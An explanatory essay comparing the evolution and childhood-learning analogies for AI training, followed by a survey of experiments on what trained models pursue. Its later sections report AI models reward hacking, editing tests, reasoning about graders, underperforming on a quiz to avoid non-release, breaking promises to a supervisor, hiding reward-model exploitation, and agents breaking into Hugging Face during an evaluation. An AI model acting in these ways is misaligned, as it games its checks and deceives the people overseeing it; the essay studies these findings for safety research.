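Yudkowsky and Soares predict what an AI will want by comparing its training to natural selection, while Pope and Turner compare that training to childhood. Which comparison is better depends on how training changes a network.

Most AI training uses *gradient descent*. A *loss function* measures how badly a network did on some examples. The network has billions of connection strengths, called *weights*, and for each one the training procedure calculates whether a slight increase would have made the result better or worse. It then moves every weight a little in the better direction. The REINFORCE example did this with two weights.

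### The only known case

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set out the argument from evolution in the institute's 2022 *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that natural selection, the only process known to have produced general intelligence, selected very strictly for one simple criterion, yet humans didn't adopt that criterion as their goal. He concludes that developers shouldn't assume an AI will want to behave well just because they trained it hard on a measure of good behavior. He expects AI training to fail in the same way because a realistic search takes the first solution that scores well, and he thinks such solutions won't be minds that aim at the criterion.

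He also points out that the link between human desires and fitness survived farming but broke with contraception, which arrived late, along with many other inventions, in a burst too fast for selection to respond. He suggests that an AI might likewise behave well for most of its development and go wrong only when it was capable enough to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its aims. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it can leave a wrong desire uncorrected for as long as that desire produces the right behavior. This is how he explains humans getting to the Moon while caring so little about fitness. This part of the argument doesn't depend much on evolution, since Turner's agent that liked red things could also score perfectly in training.

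### Squirrels and flattery

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the argument in the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and extend it in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*. One of these supplements, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, uses squirrels as an example. Selection gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts, which was much easier to produce than the ability to understand winter and plan ahead. The urge is a crude solution, since a few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide.

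Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also reinforces whatever most easily improves behavior at the moment. They give the example of chatbots, which often got better scores for pleasing users. Some developed what looks like an urge to flatter, even when the user was losing touch with reality. The developers wanted the chatbots to be helpful, but the training examples fit "say what makes people approve" equally well. In this account, developers resemble natural selection because they reward results without knowing what produces them.

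Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that the differences make kindness less likely in an AI. A small genome couldn't contain a complete guide to when lying is safe, so genes that made people care about their friends were a simpler way to make them act like friends. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it has less need for this shortcut. A network can also learn to predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as someone can predict what a drunk will say without drinking.

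Empathy may have depended on another shortcut. *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a model, and that this also affected what they felt, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. A network doesn't have a human body and has to learn about humans from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares add that concern for strangers also depended on culture, including the Christian belief that God made everyone. They don't think developers could get the same result by raising an AI like a child, because human culture was acting on human brains.

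These points are in tension with the original argument. If small differences between selection and gradient descent can determine whether a mind is kind, they might also determine whether it adopts the goal of its training. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they need only the general lesson from evolution that selecting for something doesn't reliably produce a mind that wants it. That lesson is sound, but it doesn't establish how far an AI's desires will be from the intended ones.

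### What selection acted on

Byrnes criticized the comparison before Pope did. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An outer algorithm, probably gradient descent, edits an inner one, which looks at the screen and chooses moves. In the evolution analogy, selection is the outer algorithm and the brain is the inner one. But a brain also learns, so the human case has an extra layer of learning.

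Pope bases his reply on this extra layer. Selection shaped the equipment people learn with, not the values they learn. Let *V* be a person's values, *C* her reward circuitry, *L* her learning process, *S* her surroundings, and *E* the evolutionary history behind her genes. Pope's claim is that

P(*V* | *C*, *L*, *S*, *E*) = P(*V* | *C*, *L*, *S*)

Once we know the circuitry, the learning process and the surroundings, knowing how they evolved doesn't help us predict her values any better. Pope compares humans and AI systems at three levels:

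| Role | In humans | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between nerve cells | Weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | Activity of nerve cells | Activity of the network's units |

Natural selection acts on what is in the first row, while gradient descent and human learning both act on what is in the second. The closest thing to natural selection in AI development is researchers trying out different training programs.

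Pope gives five reasons for relying on human learning:

1. It is more like AI training. Both directly change the system that does the thinking, and both brains and networks have far more adjustable parts than a genome.
2. There are more cases. Billions of people have each formed values, but the human species evolved only once.
3. The cases are more varied, because people differ in their reward circuits, their ways of learning and their upbringing.
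4. People are available to study now, while the selection pressures on our ancestors are largely a matter of guesswork.
5. Evolution had no chance of success. No ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so no one was more inclined than anyone else to value it, and selection can't act without variation.

He estimated that about 60% of the evidence on how training shapes values should come from human learning, about 4% from evolution, and the other 36% from sources such as economics, microbial ecology and machine-learning experiments. He called these weights "not very deeply considered", and later added that he had shifted quite a lot toward machine-learning results.

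The first and fifth reasons are the most convincing. Even billions of people reveal little about a learner with very different rewards, because they all have human brains and similar reward circuits. Pope accepts that humans are a tiny sample of possible minds, but thinks evolution is an even smaller one.

The fifth reason is a real difference between evolution and AI training. A language model has concepts of human values before its developers start to reinforce particular behavior, but it may have several versions of the same concept. One reader pointed out that many people value doing what is right, although even philosophers disagree about what that means. An AI could learn to value a version that its developers would reject.

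Pope's equation also applies to a narrower problem than the one developers face, because it starts with a person whose circuitry is already in place. Developers have to choose the rewards, and the history of natural selection is some evidence of how hard it is to choose rewards by their results. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, for example, the reward that led to the most eating also rewarded drinking.

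The disagreement depends partly on how much of human nature is inborn. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) raised the comparison between the two processes, and Byrnes answered that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to Steven Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides, who give learning a smaller role. If genes specify many desires in detail, then selection shaped human minds fairly directly and is a better analogy for gradient descent.

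In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that gradient descent has less of an "information bottleneck" than selection, meaning that it can put more information into a mind. He replied that this objection ignores the only observed case of an outer process producing general intelligence. But if Pope is right about learning, every childhood is another case. Since 2022, gradient descent has also produced systems with very broad abilities, which researchers can study directly.

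### Two generations are two training runs

The argument about contraception treats our ancestors' environment as humanity's training and the modern world as the test. Pope objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that nobody trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern world. Modern people have new brains that learned in the modern world. He expects two learners with different experiences to differ more than one learner does when its situation changes, so he thinks the comparison makes training look less reliable than it is. This objection is good for a network whose weights stay fixed after training, but weaker for an AI that keeps learning while people use it.

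The "sharp left turn" in the title is a forecast that an AI's abilities will suddenly become much more general while methods for keeping it aligned stop working. Its supporters point out that human abilities grew very rapidly once people were intelligent enough, even though further natural selection contributed almost nothing.

Pope attributes this to culture. If a brain makes two learning updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. When most animals die, everything they learned is lost. But if humans pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than selection.

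Pope argues that developers could repeat this only if they built an inner learner whose goals don't mention human values, gave it about a billion times more computation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers can learn little from its mistake. He still thinks progress could become very fast, for example if AI systems do AI research, but he expects it to be less abrupt than it was for humans.

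### The taste for ice cream

The two sides have argued most about ice cream. On the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky said that people evolved to want things like honey and gazelle, and that nothing in our ancestors' surroundings combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. Soares adds that people like it frozen but not melted. In their view, an observer who knew exactly what selection had favored still couldn't have predicted ice cream.

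Yudkowsky was wrong about the ingredients. Ice cream is roughly 20% sugar and 10% fat, while an equal mixture of honey and animal fat is about 41% sugar and 50% fat. But the mistake doesn't weaken his conclusion, because if people simply wanted as much sugar and fat as possible, the mixture would be more popular than ice cream.

One blogger tested the book's alternative to ice cream by serving bear fat with honey and salt at a writers' retreat. The six people who filled out a survey rated the bear fat 8.5 out of 10 on average, the same as ice cream. They were volunteers curious enough to try it, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. Still, it suggests that predicting what people will enjoy may be easier than predicting what they will produce in bulk, which also depends on practical matters such as cows being easier to farm than bears.

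The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn thinks the ice cream example is wrong, because "evolution does not grow minds, it grows hyperparameters for minds". (*Hyperparameters* are the settings of a learning process, as opposed to what it learns.) People like ice cream because eating it rewarded them. Described this way, a learner came to want something that had rewarded it, which 1a3orn thinks makes misalignment look much less likely. Pope concludes that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions, since nobody would have learned to seek ice cream if eating it had triggered no reward.

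As with juice, natural selection explains why the first spoonful of ice cream is rewarding, and learning explains the craving that follows. Soares's account leaves out the chance to intervene between the two. A designer who wanted to prevent the craving could have waited until someone ate some and then withheld the reward, without having to predict that ice cream would be invented.

But 1a3orn doesn't explain how the designer would know that a new pleasure was harmful, or whether she would be watching. Pope concedes that withholding the right rewards isn't easy, partly because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact behavior they don't know. If an AI invents something its developers never imagined, the invention may trigger a reward meant for something else before anyone notices. Comparing training to a lifetime of learning makes such mistakes easier to understand, but it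 doesn't show that they will be rare.

### Does AI training have two levels after all?

Chatbot developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People judge the chatbot's answers, and the developers train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgments. They then train the chatbot on the reward model's scores. One commenter compared the reward model to the inborn parts of the brain and the chatbot to the parts that learn. In this comparison, a reward model that scores flattery too highly would be like a tongue that responds to sucralose.

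Using a separate reward model makes AI training more like a lifetime of learning, since a child also learns from a separate source of rewards. But it weakens the claim that developers directly shape a network as they wish, because they must first express their intentions through the reward model. They do have an advantage over natural selection, because they can test the reward model and retrain it.

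Models that reason at length before they answer may offer a second parallel. Such a model may try several approaches and learn from its failures within one chain of reasoning, while outer training rewards it for the final result. A reader asked whether this already nearly met Pope's three conditions.

Another reader saw two differences. Training can reward or penalize the reasoning itself, whereas natural selection can't pass an animal's experiences to its offspring through genes. A model also starts each chain of reasoning with everything it learned before, including ideas about human values. The reader expected developers to give up the first advantage eventually by letting models reason in a form other than human language, because language isn't the best medium for every problem.

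In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman rejects the comparison with human learning. People learn and act at the same time, but deep learning separates training from use, and its training can involve an entire internet's worth of text. The commenter who discussed reward models similarly compares the long training to evolution, and what the network picks up during a single conversation to a lifetime of learning. This fits the timing of training better than Pope's comparison does, but gradient descent still adjusts the network itself, while selection adjusts instructions for growing a brain.

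Some people also point to a mathematical similarity. Suppose each offspring differs from its parent by small random changes δ, which average zero and have variance σ² in each adjustable number. Let *g* be the gradient of fitness, which lists how steeply fitness rises with each of these numbers. If an offspring's reproductive success is proportional to 1 + *g*·δ, the average change that selection passes on is

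E[δ(1 + *g*·δ)] = σ²*g*

The population therefore moves in the direction that raises fitness fastest, just as gradient descent moves in the direction that improves its own measure fastest. A critic replied that real populations split into separate groups and that randomness differs between the two processes. A bigger problem for the analogy is that *g* refers to genes in one case and to a network's weights in the other, so the two methods can work the same way and still optimize different things.

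### A designer who chose the rewards

Byrnes doesn't find the evolution analogy useful either, but he thinks Soares's forecast is plausible for the kinds of AI he expects. He imagines a designer named Ev who created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high fitness. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm, made pain unpleasant and sweetness pleasant, tested the design on the savanna, and then left them alone.

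Today Ev would find people who care intensely about tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Some take drugs to weaken the hunger she gave them. She gave them a desire to explore so that they would get to know their surroundings, and they satisfy it by playing video games indoors. She chose every reward for a sensible reason but still couldn't predict in detail what people would want. In this story, Ev corresponds to AI developers, and a human lifetime corresponds to an AI's training.

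Byrnes's story uses the analogy Pope chose, so Pope can't dismiss it by saying that selection only shapes reward circuitry. But the story depends on Ev leaving for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch an AI and correct it. Byrnes still expects that AIs will eventually act and invent things without detailed human approval. Some of Ev's surprises are also harmless. Few people would object to an AI with odd tastes in decoration if it still cared about humans.

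### Breeding dogs

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* responds to the book by comparing AI training to dog breeding. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and what surroundings they live in, much as developers choose training data and rewards. Dogs descend from wolves, but they have lower levels of stress hormones and release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, in response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. On this view, it makes more sense to ask whether dogs became what their breeders wanted than whether they pursue reproductive fitness.

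The post argues that gradient descent has advantages over breeding. Breeders must wait for useful variation, while gradient descent can adjust every weight after each batch of examples. A language model can also represent ideas such as human welfare, which no dog's genome contains. A breeder or developer can choose what to reward, whereas human brains sometimes reward people for cruelty or cheating. The post still warns that a superintelligent dog might replace humans with more attentive owners.

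*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist named Simplicia and a pessimist named Doomimir, gives examples of breeding in which the animals met the breeder's criterion in a way the breeder didn't want. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate larvae, rather than insects that bred less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbors lay fewer.

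Simplicia answers that careful designers can anticipate such results, and that developers can give much more guidance than selection did. Fitness depended only on which genes spread, and many different combinations of desires could satisfy it. She attributes the "thousand shards of desire" to this sparse feedback. A language model, by contrast, learns from billions of examples of what to output, which rule out many more possibilities.

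Doomimir replies that a good future might require getting 100 bits of information about goals exactly right. The chance of doing this at random is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, and he thinks training that makes an AI seem more human might supply only a few of those bits. Simplicia suspects that an approximate copy of human values might be good enough. Neither can measure how exact the copy must be. More examples help only if they distinguish the intended goal from other goals. Even a billion conversations can't distinguish honesty from flattery if both lead to the same answer in every one.

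### What each comparison predicts

The two comparisons lead to different forecasts and advice:

| | Training resembles evolution | Training resembles a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI will want | Odd things that happened to go with good scores | Things close to what its training rewarded |
| What happens as it gets more capable | Its aims move far from the intended ones | Its main values remain recognizable |
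| What developers should do | Stop building more capable systems for now | Choose rewards and training data carefully |

Pope illustrates the second row with someone who likes dogs. He wouldn't expect her to eliminate dogs if she gained great power over the future. He adds that many people might ruin themselves by recklessly modifying their own minds, but he doesn't think greater ability alone makes values alien.

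Chatbots that flatter their users are consistent with both forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that the developers wanted helpfulness and got something else, while Pope can say that the chatbots learned to do what had earned good ratings. A better test would be whether an AI that gets new options begins to pursue something its developers had not wanted and its training had not rewarded.

1a3orn also asks what else the evolution analogy has predicted about neural networks. One commenter listed several parallels. For example, specially constructed inputs can fool most networks, just as some chemicals can poison most organisms. 1a3orn replied that people found these parallels afterward, while ideas about the brain have helped researchers design networks, including ones that recognize images. This favors the brain as a guide to how networks learn, but it may still be a poor guide to their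 goals.

### Would learned shards survive reflection?

Turner proposed training an AI to value diamonds by rewarding it around diamonds until it formed a diamond shard. Soares also objected that, even if training does build shards, this method would at first produce only an unintelligent robot that moves toward diamonds. To become intelligent, the AI would need rewards for other things, such as understanding the world, and those rewards would build other shards. Even the diamond shard might split into desires for glittering things, cut stones, or being near diamonds.

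He expects the biggest trouble when the AI begins to reflect on its own values, because the result will depend on how it settles conflicts between them. Most people couldn't bring themselves to kill 100,000 people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or to care less about the people in front of her.

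The strength of a shard doesn't determine the outcome either. A person may greatly enjoy mocking her political opponents and have only a faint doubt about it, but she may side with the doubt after reflection. Soares therefore sees no reason to think an AI with a diamond shard would decide to maximize diamonds.

This is a serious gap in shard theory, which explains how rewards strengthen shards better than it explains how shards settle their conflicts. Turner suggests that they bargain, but we can't tell from this which values would survive. Soares holds the proposal to a high standard, though, because he is asking how to build an AI that definitely maximizes diamonds and nothing else. Turner hopes for an AI in which human welfare keeps some weight among other values. Reflection could change this mixture and still leave it acceptable, as it does in many people. Soares's examples show that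 reflection could also remove the weight on human welfare. Human learning gives limited reassurance here, because few people have ever been able to rewrite their own values.

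## What trained networks have been found to pursue

An AI that values diamonds is still a thought experiment, but researchers have trained many networks by reward and then changed the situation to see what the networks would pursue. These networks have no evolutionary past, so whatever they pursue must come from training.

A network could pursue something that only correlated with reward in training, such as a place on a map. The argument from evolution suggests that networks will do this, just as humans pursue sugar and status rather than fitness. Alternatively, several influences could compete to control a network's behavior, with the situation determining which one prevails, as shard theory predicts. A network could also pursue reward itself, or a score that stands for it, but reward itself is not a likely goal under either account.

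### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The paper calls this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them for the wrong goal.

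An agent that always runs right will still get some coins by accident. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

This is the same problem as the pouch and the kitchen. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, running right and going to the coin earn the same reward, and running right seems to be easier to learn. Putting a few coins in other places is enough to separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues got much better results when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level,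 and their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

Both accounts predict the original failure. Langosco and colleagues compare it to evolution, while a shard theorist would say that reward strengthened running right because the agent had been doing that just before it got the coin. The easy fix supports Pope and Turner's advice to choose training data carefully. But the experimenters knew which two things they had to separate, and the developers of a large system often won't know this.

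Another of these experiments looks more like godshatter. Agents got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. People similarly seek out sugar even when food is plentiful. But these agents learned to pursue keys through reinforcement in a single training run, so the result fits shard theory equally well.

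Even the CoinRun agents didn't have one consistent goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of each agent that chose its moves had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that estimated how much reward was coming.

### A network drawn to cheese and to a corner

The same researchers trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The network has 3.5 million weights and was trained with the cheese always within a five-by-five area in the corner. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

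Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. They predicted its choice from the distance between the corner and the cheese, and from the distance between the decision point and the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. These predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so the choice depended partly on the maze.

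The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach it. Walls can turn nearby cheese into a long walk, so an agent that simply planned the shortest route would respond only to the number of steps. Shard theory predicts influences like that of straight-line distance, which become active when the right thing is in view, but the argument from evolution makes no prediction about them.

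Mini and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. About halfway through, the network represents the maze with 32,768 numbers, arranged in 128 grids. In 11 of these grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. For each of 200 mazes, they replaced the numbers in those 11 grids with numbers from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the point of decision changed 40% of the time when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

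They could redirect the mouse by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, so the corner still had some influence. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they didn't find.

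Turner has admitted that when he stopped writing about shard theory, he hadn't confirmed that real systems develop several shards for different situations. He regards the maze network as later evidence that they do. It is good evidence that one network can have more than one goal and that context affects which one it pursues, but weaker evidence about how those goals formed, because Mini and colleagues studied the network after training and didn't observe which rewards had strengthened which circuits.

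### Learners that have already read about reward

The maze network learned about cheese only by playing the game. A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by humans. By the time developers train it with rewards, it already has concepts of honesty, cheating, exams and graders, and it can imitate people who are good or bad at resisting temptation.

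Neither account was written for a learner that first picks up ways of thinking from human text. Evolution had no such stage, and the baby in Pope and Turner's essay builds her juice shard from a reflex. In a language model, reward can strengthen a way of thinking that the model learned from that text. The model might reach a correct answer by imitating a conscientious programmer or by imitating a student who wants a good grade. If both give the same answer, the reward strengthens whichever one the model used.

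*Demand Characteristics: A Threat Model for Reward Seeking* compares reward seeking to the Stanford prison experiment, a 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners. Volunteers in an experiment may guess what the experimenter wants and behave accordingly. Pretrained models have already learned about reward models and safety tests, so they too can reason about what someone is testing. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this reasoning whenever it happens to lead to a high reward, even if the model had no bad goal to begin with.

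Reinforcement does seem to encourage this. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings that allow specification gaming, five of them unrelated to programming. Every model they tested gamed its task at a noticeable rate in most settings, and reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest.

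### Honest answers that taught cheating

One experiment tested shard theory's central claim about reward more directly. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, with Turner as a mentor, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems and tests for checking the answer, one of which was always wrong. For example, a test might require a program to report that the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 is 20. The only way to pass such a test is to cheat by writing a special rule for that case. This kind of specification gaming is often called *reward hacking*.

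The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They threw away every dishonest solution and checked the rest by hand, which left 146 examples. Then they trained the model on these honest solutions, but without the instruction that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated significantly more often than before. When they trained it on honest solutions with the instruction left in, it cheated less.

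The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. In its reasoning for the honest solutions, the model mentioned the tests half of the time, stated an intention to pass them 32% of the time, and pointed out that a test was wrong 20% of the time. In the example with three numbers, the model considered adding a special rule before it wrote a correct program. Training strengthened these thoughts along with the honest answer.

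Turner had suggested beforehand that training could go wrong even if it rewarded only good answers. He says the result supports the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. This experiment separates the two accounts better than CoinRun does. Someone reasoning from evolution would look for behavior that had earned a high score in training, as running right had in CoinRun, but cheating had earned nothing. One reader described the cheating as a reflex that the model learned even though it didn't help earn reward.

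There are other explanations, though. Engineers already knew that a model trained on answers it gave under some instruction tends to act as if the instruction were still there after it is removed. One reader pointed out that the training text included the reasoning, so the model was directly learning to write about passing tests. Turner's theory also covers hidden computations, and training might reproduce the same words through a different computation from the original. Azarbal agreed that training on the answers alone would be a valuable test.

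The effect also depended on how often a model cheated before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheated often at first, and the same training examples made them cheat less, though still more than when they were trained with the instruction left in.

### Does cheating spread?

A November 2025 study by Anthropic found that training models on open reward hacking, such as cheating on programming tests, made them misbehave in situations unlike those in training (cited in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). Telling the model during training that the hacks are acceptable can partly prevent this, though the model may still learn something undesirable.

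Shard theory doesn't straightforwardly predict this, because a shard for cheating on tests should be active mainly around tests. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to have strange results, but they don't claim to know which ones. Pretraining is a plausible explanation. In human writing, people who cheat at one thing are often dishonest about others, so a reward for cheating may strengthen a whole character that the model had already learned to imitate.

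OpenAI's reasoning model o3 didn't show this pattern. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study on o3 during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training, and found no misaligned behavior. The model had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during this training, so there was less cheating for reward to strengthen.

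They did find that o3 increasingly reasoned about how someone might be grading or monitoring it, which they call *metagaming*. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which o3 said it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though it had never trained on such tests. It also searched more often for a program that might be grading it. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because metagaming increased even where o3's reasoning stayed about the same length.

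Metagaming depended on the situation. In one test, o3 learned that a high score on a quiz would prevent its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. As training went on, it talked more and more often about being tested. When the instructions said instead that a low score would prevent its release, there was no such increase.

Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. If the training had simply replaced one goal with another, the results of both tests should have moved in the same direction. The difference is easier to reconcile with shard theory, but the theory didn't predict which results would get worse.

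A model can reason about a grader without trying to please it. *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes: A Tirade* expresses doubt that the published transcripts show any metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves say that metagaming isn't harmful in itself, and that on several tests o3 misbehaved about as often at the end of this training as at the start.

### Siding with the grader

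A model that wants to please its grader will behave just like one that wants to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended. To tell these apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

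(share of code in a style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (share when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

The result is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows the users' preference. The documents have to describe both preferences because, if they described only the grader's, the model might treat it as the users' preference too.

The researchers applied this method to four stages of o3's training, all before safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its preferences among those three changed much less.

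They also used documents about honesty. In some, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in others it was the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. It broke the promise this often:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
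|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, o3's honesty in this test depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. The result was similar in a test where it could falsify reports.

Training that rewards cheating makes this tendency stronger. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far these models favored the grader's style of code. Learning to cheat had raised the figure from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The fictional documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than that one way of cheating.

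Anthropic deliberately produced a similar aim by training Llama 3.3 70B to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. The model went on to seek high scores from reward models in cases that its training hadn't covered.

### Is this the pursuit of reward?

These results don't fit either account very well. The o3 experiments show beliefs about reward gaining influence during ordinary training, in a model that nobody was trying to make care about its grader. The REINFORCE example, with its added feature for expected reward, allows for this. The experiments don't refute Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement wouldn't spontaneously produce reward optimizers, because the model never had to choose between getting reward and doing the task.

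The comparison with evolution is weaker here. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, but language models have a concept of a grader, so training can favor reasoning about the grader. Pope saw a model's existing concepts as an advantage for developers, but the experiments suggest that reward can strengthen the concept of a grader rather than concepts of human values. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite this as support for their view.

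Højmark and colleagues, who don't claim that o3 pursues reward everywhere, suggest that a model might rely on habits for pleasing users in ordinary conversation and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. On that view, concern with the grader would be a kind of learned shard. We can't tell from their method whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

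The target may also be something close to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that desires related to reward are about as plausible as a desire for reward itself, and carry different risks. Redwood Research has also reported that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat because it raises their score, and that recent models also care about the scores of the agents they work with. Helping another agent score higher doesn't raise a model's own score unless it shares in that agent's reward.

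In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Redwood Research concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. An agent might want that information to get a high score or just to learn what its task was, and the motive alone doesn't show which. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published two months before the incident, calls the misalignment in current models "still somewhat incoherent".

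The evidence that ordinary training creates a concern with the grader comes from only one training run. In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Højmark and colleagues had warned that poorly designed documents could cause a negative result, since they had revised their own many times before the method worked reliably. Olmo's training may also have differed from o3's in some way that matters.

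Cheating also varies between models from the same company. In June 2026, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. By December, a report had found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Their developers may have weakened the models' desire for a high score, or the models may have learned that cheating is no longer rewarded.
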